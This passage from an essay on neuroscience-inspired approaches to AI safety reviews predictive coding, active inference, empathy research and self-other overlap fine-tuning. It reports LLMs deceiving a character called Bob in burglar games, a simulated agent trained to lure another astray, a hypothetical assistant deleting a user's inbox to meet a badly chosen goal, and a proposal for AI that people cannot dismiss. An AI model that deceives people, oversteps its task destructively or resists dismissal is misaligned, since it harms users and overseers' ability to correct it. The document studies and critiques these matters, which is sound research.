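An old objection to predictive processing is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal expects to eat and move around, so a dark room would soon become very surprising. This answers the objection, but the animal leaves the room because it expects to leave, and the theory doesn't explain where that expectation came from. Evolution can supply it in animals, but in an AI system it has to come from the designers or the training.

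Critics also argue that no observation could refute the free energy principle. Friston largely agrees and has compared it to a principle of mechanics, which researchers apply rather than test. Specific theories built on it, such as predictive coding, can fail, as the recordings from early visual areas show. This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a tool for building models, but a principle that describes careful and reckless agents equally well is much less useful in an argument about safety, because it gives no reason to expect an agent to be careful.

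### Replacing backpropagation

Nearly all artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output. Neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do this, partly because the change to one connection depends on activity in many distant layers. In predictive coding, each change depends only on nearby activity and the local error. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) gives a practical reason to look for an alternative to backpropagation, which uses a lot of memory and energy and has to process its layers one after another.

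Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that predictive coding can approximate the weight changes of backpropagation. In *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (2021), Rosenbaum found that the strict version of predictive coding doesn't compute the same changes. To get them, researchers have to calculate all the predictions once, in an ordinary pass through the network, and hold them fixed while the errors settle. With the largest step size, this procedure becomes what Rosenbaum calls "just backpropagation with extra steps" and produces exactly the same weight changes.

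| Training method | Time on digits | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 8 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Strict predictive coding | 31 seconds | Failed to converge |
| Fixed predictions, small steps | 29 seconds | 848 seconds |
| Fixed predictions, full steps | 13 seconds | 300 seconds |

Supporters reply that speed shouldn't be measured on ordinary computers. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020) concedes that one round of settling takes about as much computation as a whole backward pass, but argues that all the layers could settle at once on parallel hardware. Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023) tested that argument in *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* and proved that an error still has to travel from the output one layer at a time, so a layer ten steps from the output receives no error signal until the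 tenth step. The variants they studied can therefore never be faster than backpropagation on the same problem.

*A Stable, Fast, and Fully Automatic Learning Algorithm for Predictive Coding Networks* (Salvatori, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduces a variant that avoids part of this problem by updating the weights at every step, without waiting for the errors to settle. In principle this is faster than backpropagation on parallel hardware, but only if the network trains on its entire dataset at once, which large networks don't do. On CIFAR-10, the image network AlexNet reached 72.4% accuracy with the new variant, compared with 64.6% for older predictive coding and 75.6% for backpropagation. In tiny language models, the variant did better than backpropagation at filling in missing words but worse at predicting the next word.

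The accuracy gap between predictive coding and backpropagation has kept shrinking. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026, *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*) trained a ten-layer network on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Nobody had trained a predictive coding network at that scale before. The right answer was missing from the network's top five guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. The researchers changed how training nudges the output towards the right answer, which mattered little on easier images but a lot on harder ones. Efficiency on special hardware was the main practical reason for wanting such networks, but the researchers say it is unclear whether the networks would achieve it.

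Predictive coding, the brain's supposed learning rule, can nearly match backpropagation on images, but nobody has shown that it is better or that it works for a modern LLM. For safety, what happens after training matters more. In the usual design for classifying images, a trained predictive coding network produces its answer in a single forward pass, as an ordinary network does. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses this to switch the same network between the two training methods. Such a network doesn't check its predictions against the world while it runs, so if it behaves differently from an ordinary network, the difference has to come from the weights it learned.

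The networks that scale have also lost much of what made the theory attractive. Salvatori's and Kerjan's teams both leave out precision and weight all errors equally. Zahid and colleagues show that when predictive coding matches backpropagation exactly, it has either removed all uncertainty from the middle layers or stopped doing Bayesian inference. They also report that traditional predictive coding, which predicts the image from the label, has consistently failed to exceed 80% accuracy on handwritten digits, where ordinary networks exceed 98%. The ImageNet result therefore can't support the argument that predictive systems are safe because they represent uncertainty.

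### Language models and the language network

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* describes training LLMs to predict the next word as a form of predictive coding. The resemblance is loose, since in an LLM errors arise only at the output and only during training, and the layers don't pass predictions and errors to each other. But the brain and the LLM might still share a goal, which would make them similar at Marr's computational level.

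Two studies made this idea popular. *The Neural Architecture of Language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. For some of the data, the best models explained nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to explain. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain recordings better, but models that were better at other language tasks did not. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine people with epilepsy listening to a half-hour podcast. Activity before a word began already carried information about that word, and activity afterwards reflected how surprising the word was, as measured by an LLM. This is better evidence than a general match between models and brains because it concerns prediction itself. However, neighbouring words carry information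 about each other, so some of the activity before a word may reflect the words already heard.

Antonello and Huth offered another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2022). A model that learns to predict words has to learn grammar, meaning and topic, and these features would help describe a brain that processes language for any purpose. They found that skill at predicting the next word was not the best explanation of why some representations matched the brain better than others. Within a single model, the layers that were best at predicting upcoming words matched the brain less well than other layers. If shared prediction caused the match, one would expect those layers to match the brain better.

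In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf's team had used. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had often split sentences at random into fitting and test sets, so many test sentences had close neighbours in the fitting set. With that split, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the LLMs did. Feghhi's team then kept neighbouring sentences in the same set and focused on a dataset of short passages. Sentence length, position in the passage and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the trained models explained there. Context and sentence structure added a little.

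More training doesn't keep improving the match either. In a study at the Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing conference in November 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed language models through training. The correlation with the brain's language network peaked fairly early, while the models' performance kept rising, according to Foom, an AI safety news site. The researchers found that the match followed the models' grasp of linguistic rules more closely than their knowledge of the world or ability to reason. A growing resemblance to the language network therefore doesn't explain why current LLMs are so much more capable than briefly trained ones.

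Even a perfect match between a model and the brain's language network would be little evidence that the model is safe. The network handles words and grammar, and people use it as much when they lie as when they tell the truth. Similarity is already weak evidence, and it is weaker here because this brain region doesn't produce the safety property being claimed.

### The case that predictive systems are safer

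The direct arguments for safety mostly concern active inference and start from its explicit model. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023) proposes systems that inspect their own internal states and report on their decisions with a measure of confidence. Da Costa and Zhao's team call active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making" because users can write an agent's goals into its model, and the agent then avoids outcomes its model gives a low probability. They have in mind applications such as robot-assisted surgery, where one bad outcome can outweigh many good ones.

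Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), who include Friston, go further in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*. They define an agent's well-being as ln P(d), the log probability of its data under its own model, and harm as the negative of that. An aligned AI would learn a person's model of the world, including their preferences, act to fulfil those preferences, and ask questions when a request was unclear. They describe this part of their work as "necessarily conceptual", because nobody has yet built active inference agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own. The practical successes they cite are much more modest, such as AXIOM, a system that mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps.

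Rao and colleagues argue that LLMs lack actions, compositional structure and episodic memory. An LLM can write that an avocado is soft, for example, without ever having pressed one. The researchers propose a design in which one set of networks chooses actions and sends a copy of each to another set, which models the world and predicts what will happen. The system then compares the prediction with the result. The researchers argue that people's experience of acting helps them reject imagined events that break the laws of physics, and that a grounded AI could likewise recognise some of its own hallucinations. Breaking a task into reusable parts would make the system easier to interpret. A memory for surprising episodes, replayed while the system is offline, would keep its knowledge up to date.

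Keeping the world model separate from the part that acts could be useful, because an overseer could check a plan's predicted effects before allowing it to go ahead. But this is good engineering whether or not the cortex works that way, and the article contains no experiment on safety. Its check on hallucinations would also miss many harmful ones, since an invented court case is physically possible. Actions and memory increase what a system can do, and a better model of consequences helps with harmful plans as much as with harmless ones. Part of the article's case against LLMs is also out of date, because it cites their poor results on ARC-AGI-2, which the best model has since nearly solved.

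### What experiments have measured

At least one safety property has been tested directly. Salvatori and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. If a network is 92% confident in its answers on a set of images but gets 80% of them right, its calibration error on that set is 0.12. AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an average calibration error of 0.12 with backpropagation and 0.05 with their version of predictive coding. The advantage grew when they blurred, rotated or otherwise corrupted the images. The predictive coding network was better calibrated on moderately corrupted images than the backpropagation network was on clean ones.

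This result matters for safety because a system that reports doubt accurately can pass hard cases to a person. It comes from one small network, though, and the better-calibrated version was about 3 percentage points less accurate. The comparison was with plain backpropagation, and a fairer test would use an ordinary network whose calibration had been corrected after training. Engineers can often make that correction by dividing the network's outputs by a single well-chosen number, although it tends to fail on corrupted images, where predictive coding did best.

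*Predify* (2021) added predictive feedback to existing image networks and made adversarial attacks on them succeed less often. The networks were still far less robust than those with the best defences, which draw little on biology. Large prediction errors inside a predictive network also may not work as an alarm for unusual inputs, because Rosenbaum found that the size of the errors didn't necessarily correspond to anything surprising in the input.

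All these experiments used networks that label images. No experiment seems to have tested whether an active inference agent is more honest, accepts correction more readily or does less harm than a matched baseline.

### Badly chosen preferences

The hypothetical assistant that deleted the inbox did what active inference requires. It had an explicit goal, correctly predicted the consequences of each plan and chose the one with no risk. "Risk" in the formula is the distance between the predicted outcomes and the agent's preferences, so it includes danger to other people only if those preferences do. The main objection to the safety claims is that an agent with badly chosen preferences will pursue them whether its designers call them rewards, desires or expectations.

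Work within the field supports the objection. Da Costa and Zhao's team point out that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves exactly like some active inference agent. If the first is dangerous, so is the second. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the two approaches, treats reward as simply an outcome the agent prefers, and the agent can learn to prefer others. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) discusses misaligned preferences and says that a computer's preferences should match its user's, but the theory doesn't ensure that they will.

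Designers also can't easily avoid the problem by choosing preferences carefully. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) argues that specifying everything people care about is impractical, and perhaps impossible, so an agent will usually pursue a partial substitute. It gives the example of King Midas, who starved after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold.

One reply is that active inference doesn't depend on a single reward. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) describes intelligence as satisfying many constraints, and treats reward learning as the special case in which one outcome matters far more than the rest. An assistant that also expected its user's messages to survive would not delete them. But a designer can add the same condition to a reward function, and with either approach someone has to anticipate that the condition is needed.

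Defenders can also point to transparency. If preferences are written out as probabilities, people can read and correct them. This is true of small models whose parts have human labels, but it becomes less true as agents learn their own preferences or use deep networks to represent the world, which Da Costa and Zhao's team recommend as a promising step. People can also read a preference and still miss the trouble with it, because one like "the inbox is empty at five o'clock" looks harmless.

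The most substantial reply is that the agent should learn people's preferences instead of having them written in. An assistant that was unsure what its user wanted would have a reason to ask before deleting anything. This does address the objection, though it doesn't depend on a theory of the brain, since researchers in reinforcement learning have proposed much the same thing. One remaining difficulty is that an agent driven to reduce ambiguity may run experiments as well as ask questions. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues expect exploration to come first in unfamiliar surroundings, and an agent can learn what a command does by running it. Another is that they define well-being as the extent to which people's experience matches their model, so an AI could raise people's score by teaching them to expect less.

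Learning what someone wants is also different from caring about it. A swindler, for example, has to know what the victim wants. The same authors note that an agent could use its understanding of other minds to cooperate or compete, depending on its objectives.

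## Can empathy circuits be copied into AI?

Most people who understand others also care about them to some degree, and the usual explanation is empathy. The word covers sharing another person's feelings, working out what they feel, and wanting them to be well. Proposals to copy empathy into AI mostly start from shared feeling, because parts of the brain respond both to a person's own experience and to someone else's. Proponents hope that an AI that represented other people much as it represents itself would be less likely to deceive or harm them.

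### Mirror neurons

In the summer of 1991, Vittorio Gallese and Giacomo Rizzolatti were studying how monkeys' brains control movement. Gallese noticed that some cells that fired when a monkey grasped an object also fired when the monkey only watched a person grasp it. The group later named these cells mirror neurons (Quanta Magazine, *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons*, 2024).

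Researchers soon used mirror neurons to explain how people read intentions, learn language and feel empathy. In 2000 the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran predicted that they would do for psychology what DNA did for biology. Others proposed that a "broken" mirror system causes the social difficulties of autistic people, but Yates and Hobson (2020), in *Continuing to look in the mirror*, found too little evidence for this.

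Gregory Hickok's book *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014) collects the objections to the claim that people understand actions by simulating them in their own motor system. If that claim were true, damage to the motor system should destroy the understanding. Yet many people who lose the ability to speak after a stroke can still understand speech. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* adds that the monkey experiments recorded the cells without separately testing whether the monkeys understood anything. Treating the cells' firing as a sign of understanding is therefore a reverse inference, in which a mental process is inferred from brain activity.

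Many cells in the same area also respond differently when the monkey acts and when it watches someone else act. Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009), in *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, recorded 64 neurons that send signals to the spinal cord. About half changed their firing while the monkey watched someone grip an object. But 17 of the 64 fired when the monkey grasped food and stopped firing completely when it watched. The researchers speculate that this helps keep the monkey from copying what it sees.

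In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2022) reassessed mirror neuron research using studies of patients, brain stimulation and patterns of brain activity. They concluded that mirror areas help people tell one type of grip from another, but don't help them infer why someone is gripping. They also think mirror neurons get their mirror properties from learning. A baby who reaches for a toy sees its own hand reaching, so cells for doing and seeing become linked. Heyes told BrainFacts that "it's very easy to make mirror neurons" and just as easy to stop them from working as mirror neurons (*What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*).

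*Learning to understand others' actions* defends the middle position that mirror neurons come from learning but still contribute to understanding. This is reasonable, since a cell's origin doesn't determine what it does. But the learning account also implies that mirror-like units could appear in any AI network that has to connect its own actions with similar ones it observes, whether or not it treats anyone well.

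Little direct evidence links mirror areas to empathy. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* describes an imaging study in which people with stronger mirror activity scored higher on an empathy questionnaire. The activity accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores, a correlation of about 0.63. Correlations that large from small imaging studies usually shrink when researchers repeat the studies with more people.

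### Shared pain

Studies of pain provide better evidence for shared feeling. Singer and colleagues (2004) scanned 16 women while each woman's partner sat next to the scanner. Either the woman or her partner received a painful shock to the hand, and a signal showed her whose turn it was. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, two regions associated with the unpleasantness of pain, were active in both cases. Regions that register where a pain is and what it feels like were active only when the woman herself received the shock.

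However, a single point in a brain scan covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two groups of cells in one place can look like one. Krishnan and colleagues (2016) therefore examined the whole pattern of activity. They scanned 28 people while they felt painful heat or looked at photographs of hands and feet being hurt, then built one statistical model to recognise felt pain and another for observed pain. Each model could tell more intense from less intense pain of its own kind with 100% accuracy in people whose scans had not been used to build it, but did no better than chance on the other kind.

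Comparing heat on the skin with a photograph of someone else in pain may exaggerate how separately the brain handles felt and observed pain, because the two differ in many ways besides whose pain it is. Rütgen and colleagues (2015) gave some of 102 volunteers a placebo they believed was a painkiller. It reduced their own pain, their empathy for another person in pain, and activity in the shared brain regions. In a second experiment with 50 people, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids cancelled the placebo's effects on both pain and empathy. Felt and observed pain therefore probably share some component, perhaps the unpleasantness, but the brain as a whole represents them very differently. Making an AI's representations of itself and others nearly identical would go beyond what the brain does.

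### Altruists, psychopathy and distress

If shared activity contributes to kindness, unusually kind people should have more of it. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2018) compared 25 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 27 similar people who had not. The donors' anterior insula responded more similarly to their own pain and a stranger's pain. In an earlier study of 19 donors and 20 other people, Marsh and colleagues (2014) found that the donors' right amygdala was larger and responded more strongly to frightened faces.

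Decety and colleagues (2013) showed pictures of injuries to 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored high on a standard measure of psychopathy. When these 37 men imagined the injury happening to themselves, their brains responded in the typical way. When the prisoners imagined the injury happening to someone else, those with more of the callous and manipulative traits had weaker responses in the insula and amygdala.

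People with psychopathy apparently can share others' feelings to a large extent but do so less by default. Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men films of hands touching or hurting each other. The offenders' brains responded less, but the gap became much smaller when the researchers asked everyone to empathize with the people in the films. An AI system could similarly have overlapping representations but not use them when it decides what to do.

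All these studies compare existing groups, most of them small, so they can't show that shared activity causes kindness. Something else about kidney donors may explain both their generosity and their scan results.

In 1995, James Blair proposed a causal mechanism for how people learn to avoid violence, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. He started from observations that some animals stop attacking when an opponent signals submission. In his account, a sad or frightened face, or the sound of crying, automatically interrupts aggression in people too. A child who hits others and sees their distress comes to find even the thought of hitting unpleasant. He argued that the mechanism works poorly in people with psychopathy, so they don't learn this aversion.

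Tests of the proposal have had mixed results. Blair and colleagues (1997) found that 18 men with psychopathy sweated less than 18 other men when they saw pictures of people in distress, but responded normally to threatening pictures. Blair also predicted that people with psychopathy would treat moral wrongs, such as hitting, like breaches of convention, such as talking in class. The 10 he tested instead judged breaches of convention to be about as serious as moral wrongs, perhaps because they wanted to appear reformed. When Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 offenders a test that made it harder to appear reformed in this way, overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

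The strongest evidence that a victim's distress discourages harm comes from rats. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020) let rats choose between two levers that gave food, then made each rat's preferred lever also shock a neighbouring rat. On average, the rats then used that lever less. When the researchers silenced the anterior cingulate cortex with a drug, the rats avoided the harmful lever less, though they could still change their choices when the food changed. This fairly selective intervention is close to ideal evidence for a safety property. But even without the drug, rats no longer avoided the harmful lever when it gave three times as much food as the other, though they did when it gave twice as much.

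It is also unclear whether the rats cared about their neighbour or just disliked the squeals. The difference would matter in a machine. A robot built to avoid signs of distress could do so by not hurting people, but also by leaving the room or stopping them from crying out.

### Self-other overlap fine-tuning

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, has made the most direct attempt to turn this research into a training method. In a 2024 online post, *Self-Other Overlap*, its staff proposed making a model's internal activity similar when it reasons about itself and about others, while preserving its performance. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) then tested the method on LLMs in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They cite the studies of kidney donors and psychopathy, along with findings that altruists lie less when a lie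 would hurt someone and that people with psychopathic traits deceive more. They infer that overlap may influence honesty as well as empathy.

The training uses pairs of unfinished prompts. One prompt tells the model that it is planning to steal an item and asks which room it would point out to itself. The other is the same except that "Bob" replaces "you" and "yourself". The researchers run the model on both prompts and record the activity at one point in one layer. The loss is the average squared difference:

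loss = (1/d) × Σₖ (aₖ − bₖ)²

Here aₖ is the activity of unit k on the prompt about the model, bₖ is its activity on the prompt about Bob, and d is the number of units. Suppose three units have activities of 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4 on the first prompt and 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 on the second. The differences are 0, 0.4 and −0.3, so the loss is (0 + 0.16 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.08. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to lower the loss, without using any examples of honest answers.

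In the test, the model plays a thief in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap item and another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is which. Both want the expensive item, and Bob asks where it is. If the model points him to the cheap item, the researchers count the answer as deceptive. They trained each model five times and tested each resulting model on 250 versions of the story, with items and rooms that had not appeared in training. As a control, they asked the untrained models to be honest with Bob. They also measured general ability with MT-Bench, a set of questions scored out of 10.

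| Model | Deceptive answers before training | With a request to be honest | After overlap training | MT-Bench before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.2% | 7.26, 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.3% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

These large effects partly carried over to other stories. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models went from almost always misleading Bob to never doing so, while Mistral hardly changed and still misled him in 99.7% of cases. In an escape-room story, Mistral's rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%, and the larger models' rates fell to 6.6% and 0.5%.

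### Two sets of numbers

Carauleanu and colleagues reported different figures for Mistral 7B in an earlier workshop version of the paper, where deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9%. Part of the difference is in the training. The workshop version compared the model's outputs (its scores for possible next words) on the two prompts, because this took less computation. The later version compared activity inside the model, which is closer to the original idea.

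The change of method can't explain the different starting points of 95.2% and 73.6%, since both were measured before overlap training. The model and the wording of the story are the same, and the researchers don't explain the gap. They may have generated different items and rooms, or run the model with different settings. For example, only the later version mentions compressing the model's weights and using a chat format.

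Whatever the cause, the test is sensitive to small details. In the later version, changing Bob's name, the description of the goal and the wording of the question lowered the untrained Mistral's rate from 73.6% to 40.4%. Results on the other stories also differed between the two versions. In the workshop version, Mistral improved a lot on the treasure hunt and very little on the escape room, while in the later version it did the opposite. The drop on the main test after training is too large to be an accident of wording, but the figures are weak evidence of how often these models would deceive someone in other situations.

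### What the loss rewards

The loss measures only how different two sets of numbers are and doesn't include Bob's interests. A model can lower it by distinguishing less between sentences about itself and sentences about Bob. In the burglar story, this alone could produce the honest answer, without any added concern for Bob. A thief advising himself would name the room with the expensive item, so a model that confuses Bob with itself will name that room to him too.

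The sample answers fit this explanation. After training, Mistral correctly directed Bob to the espresso machine in the dining room, then added, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that some honest answers came with justifications that the model seemed to invent afterwards.

A second experiment, with simulated agents, shows the same problem more clearly. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent, which doesn't know, follows it. The researchers first trained the blue agent to lure the red one to the wrong landmark. They then trained it to have similar internal activity whether or not the red agent was in view, while a second term in the loss kept its movements close to the original ones. The blue agent mostly stopped luring the red one, although the reward for deception was still in place. But this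 training teaches the blue agent to act as if nobody else were there. The red agent benefits because the blue agent ignores it and goes to the goal.

The researchers also found that overlap alone could separate honest agents from deceptive ones, with 100% accuracy when they averaged over enough episodes. But the honest agents had no reason to respond to the red agent, so their high overlap could reflect indifference. An agent that actively helped the red agent would have to notice it, and its overlap might be as low as a deceptive agent's.

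An assistant that confuses itself with others could also be useless. If a user says she wants a coffee, the assistant should bring her one, not get one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues anticipated this problem and tested whether the models could still identify where Bob thought an object was when he had seen it in a different room. Two models remained 100% correct, and the largest fell to 95.2%. These results are good evidence against the claim that training merges the model with Bob entirely. They don't show that the remaining overlap amounts to concern, because deceiving Bob also requires keeping track of what he believes.

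It is also uncertain whether overlap caused the honesty. In Gemma, deceptive answers fell by 91 points, but the difference between the two representations did not change in the layers the researchers had chosen to measure. They then measured a different set of layers and found a reduction there. The second measurement may well be the right one, but it is weaker evidence because they chose it after seeing the first result.

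Overlap may also disappear in an agent that keeps learning from rewards. Suppose a robot values recharging its own battery at 10, and overlap leads it to value another robot's recharging at 2. When the other robot recharges, the first robot gets no reward, so the error is 0 − 2 = −2. If the first robot corrects its estimate by half of each error, the value drops to 1, then 0.5, and soon almost to zero. People face the same pressure and still feel empathy, so the brain presumably protects it somehow. If so, engineers would need to copy that protection, which overlap training doesn't include.

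### The missing comparisons

Asking the models to be honest is a weak control, since it didn't change the larger models' answers. A matched control would train the same weights for the same time on examples of honest answers. That training would almost certainly do well on the burglar story, so it would be more useful to compare the two methods on other kinds of lie. Overlap training has the advantage that nobody needs to label answers as honest. If it carried over to new situations better than ordinary honesty training, that would be a strong argument for it, whatever the reason.

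Ordinary training can reduce deception without an overlap loss. *Deception in Dialogue* reports that reinforcement learning over whole conversations reduced deceptive behaviour by 77.6% relative to other models. Overlap training reduced Mistral's deceptive answers by about 77%. The tests are too different to show which method is better, but since ordinary training achieved a similar figure, a reduction of this size isn't evidence that overlap has a special effect.

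A second useful control would apply the same loss to unrelated pairs, such as prompts about Bob and prompts about Alice. If this made the model equally honest, the connection between self and other would not be the cause.

Becoming more honest in one situation is also poor evidence of empathy. Researchers at Anthropic note that lie detectors developed for one type of lie have often failed on others, which suggests that lies don't all depend on the same internal process. Empathy sometimes even makes people lie. Lupoli and colleagues (2017) found that people who felt compassion were more likely to give falsely kind feedback.

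Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their stories are simplified. They intend the method to complement other safety training and want to test it on models that conceal their intentions over long periods. They also plan to train LLMs with a term that preserves ability, as they did with simulated agents. No independent group seems to have published a replication with the missing controls, so this is still early work, and the models are now old. Training all three models took about 65 minutes on one processor, so the controls would be easy to add.

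### Mirror units in a small network

In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) investigated whether mirror-like units can arise without anyone adding them. Wyrick trained small networks to choose Frog's moves in a game where Frog and Toad advance together. A player who runs out of energy gets stuck and holds up the other, so helping often benefits the helper too. Frog can hop, jump for food, leap ahead or give energy to Toad. The networks learned from millions of game positions, each labelled with roughly the best move.

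In one network that chose the labelled move 92% of the time, four units in the first layer became more active when either player was in distress. One unit's average activity was 0.003 when neither player was in distress, 0.054 when Frog was, 0.039 when Toad was, and 0.129 when both were. Wyrick compared the four units to mirror neurons and traced where their signals went.

The mirror units mostly fed a unit that made Frog leap ahead, which Wyrick interprets as self-protection. A separate route led to helping and depended on units that distinguish Toad's distress from Frog's, with no input from the mirror units. A third route also led to helping. It combined both kinds of units, and its strongest input came from a unit that responds mainly to Toad. Wyrick regards this third route as a basis for empathy. A less hopeful reading of the wiring is that a network protects itself unless it can distinguish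 its own trouble from someone else's, and needs that distinction to help. Distress can similarly lead people to sometimes turn away from suffering to spare themselves.

The comparison with mirror neurons may be unnecessary. The game codes hopping as 4 or 5 and distress as 9, the highest code for what a player is doing. A unit that only adds these codes would be more active when either player was in distress. Wyrick's index of mirror activity also peaked early in training and then declined as the networks got better at the game, so good play didn't require much mirroring. Nobody removed the mirror units to see whether Frog stopped helping. Wyrick mentions finding similar patterns in transformers but gives no figures.

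### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a more ambitious proposal. He told a conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts (Rogelberg, 2025). According to illuminem's summary, he argues that people won't be able to keep a more intelligent system submissive, so it will have to care about them. The only working example he sees of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to build this, but he was still promoting the idea in a radio interview in February 2026 (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

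Other researchers had mixed reactions. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, disagreed with the framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed in part and suggested building both submission to humans and empathy into AI, along with many simpler rules such as not running people over.

Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, questions whether a maternal instinct exists. In people, care for children depends heavily on experience, and fathers and adoptive parents provide it too. In mice, however, researchers have found a circuit for parental care. When Wu and colleagues (2014) destroyed a specific group of cells in the hypothalamus, both males and females became much worse parents. When they activated the same cells in males that would normally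 attack pups, the males stopped attacking and groomed the pups. The biological evidence behind Hinton's proposal is therefore stronger than the evidence behind mirror neurons.

The comparison with AI is weaker. A baby's cries work because mothers evolved to respond to them, over a very long period in which neglected babies tended to die. Developers would have to build that responsiveness into AI themselves and get it right before the system became more powerful than they are. A caring mother also overrules her child, often correctly. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", as TechCentral.ie quotes him. But a system that people can't dismiss doesn't accept correction, so the proposal would give up one safety property to secure another.

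### Whom empathy favours

Mothers also put their own children first, and empathy in general is partial. Hein and colleagues (2010) had 16 football fans watch male supporters of their own team and of a rival team receive painful shocks. The fans could take half of the other man's pain themselves, and they did this more often for supporters of their own team. The more a fan's anterior insula responded to a fellow supporter's pain, the more he helped. Fans who had a stronger response in a brain area associated with reward when a rival suffered helped rivals less.

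The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy is a bad moral guide because it works like a spotlight, drawing attention to one person nearby and away from many others further off. In an experiment by Batson and colleagues (1995), participants read about a seriously ill girl and could move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more. About three quarters of those encouraged to imagine her feelings did so, compared with a third of those told to stay objective.

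Yet without empathy, many people might not help at all. In an earlier experiment by Batson and colleagues (1981), students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Among students who could easily leave instead, 10 of 11 volunteered if they believed Elaine was like them, but only 2 of 11 if they believed she was not. The experimenters used similarity to produce empathy, so the result is evidence both that empathy leads to helping and that it favours people like oneself.

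An AI with human-like empathy might therefore help the user it is talking to in ways that harm people it never interacts with. Engineers could try to avoid this by choosing whom the training covers. Overlap training with prompts about Bob worked at least as well when the burglar was named Oliver, which is mildly encouraging, but the two characters differ only in name. Nobody has tested whether the effect extends to groups of people, or to someone whose interests conflict with Bob's.

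Bloom would rather cultivate compassion, by which he means caring about people without sharing their feelings. Steven Byrnes traces compassion to innate social drives. Klimecki and colleagues (2014) found evidence that compassion is distinct from sharing feelings. They trained volunteers to share the feelings of people in distressing videos. The training increased activity in the anterior insula, where kidney donors had more overlap, and made the volunteers feel worse. When the same volunteers then practised compassion, their mood recovered, and activity increased in a different set of regions.

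## Do the brain's drives tell us what AI will want?

People look after children, eat when hungry and avoid pain partly because of innate drives, and an AI has no drives unless its design or training provides them. Jeff Hawkins and Steven Byrnes have similar views of how the brain is organised, but Hawkins concludes that an AI without the brain's drives would be safe. Byrnes concludes that its designers would have to supply some substitute, and that nobody yet knows how to make the substitute safe.

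### Intelligence without drives

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins makes his case in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He divides the brain into a "new" part, the neocortex, and an "old" part, which is everything else. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet, makes up about 75% of the human brain. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview about the book, he describes the neocortex as about 150,000 small columns of cells with nearly the same circuit. Each column learns its own model of the things a person meets, and the columns "vote" on what is in front of the person. Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn such a model.

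He has several reasons for thinking that one learning method does all of this. The circuits for vision, touch and language look much alike. The human neocortex grew large within a few million years, which is long enough for an existing circuit to be copied many times but probably too short for many new ones to evolve. In blind people, the visual part of the neocortex is used for other tasks. People can also learn skills they didn't evolve to have, such as writing software.

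Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can guide a traveller but has no desires. In his account, desires come from the old brain. When someone is hungry, the neocortex might recall two places with food, one of them across a field where tigers live. The old brain reacts to the thought of tigers with alarm, and the person decides against going there. A machine modelled on the neocortex alone could store the locations of the food and the tigers, but it would not feel hunger or alarm.

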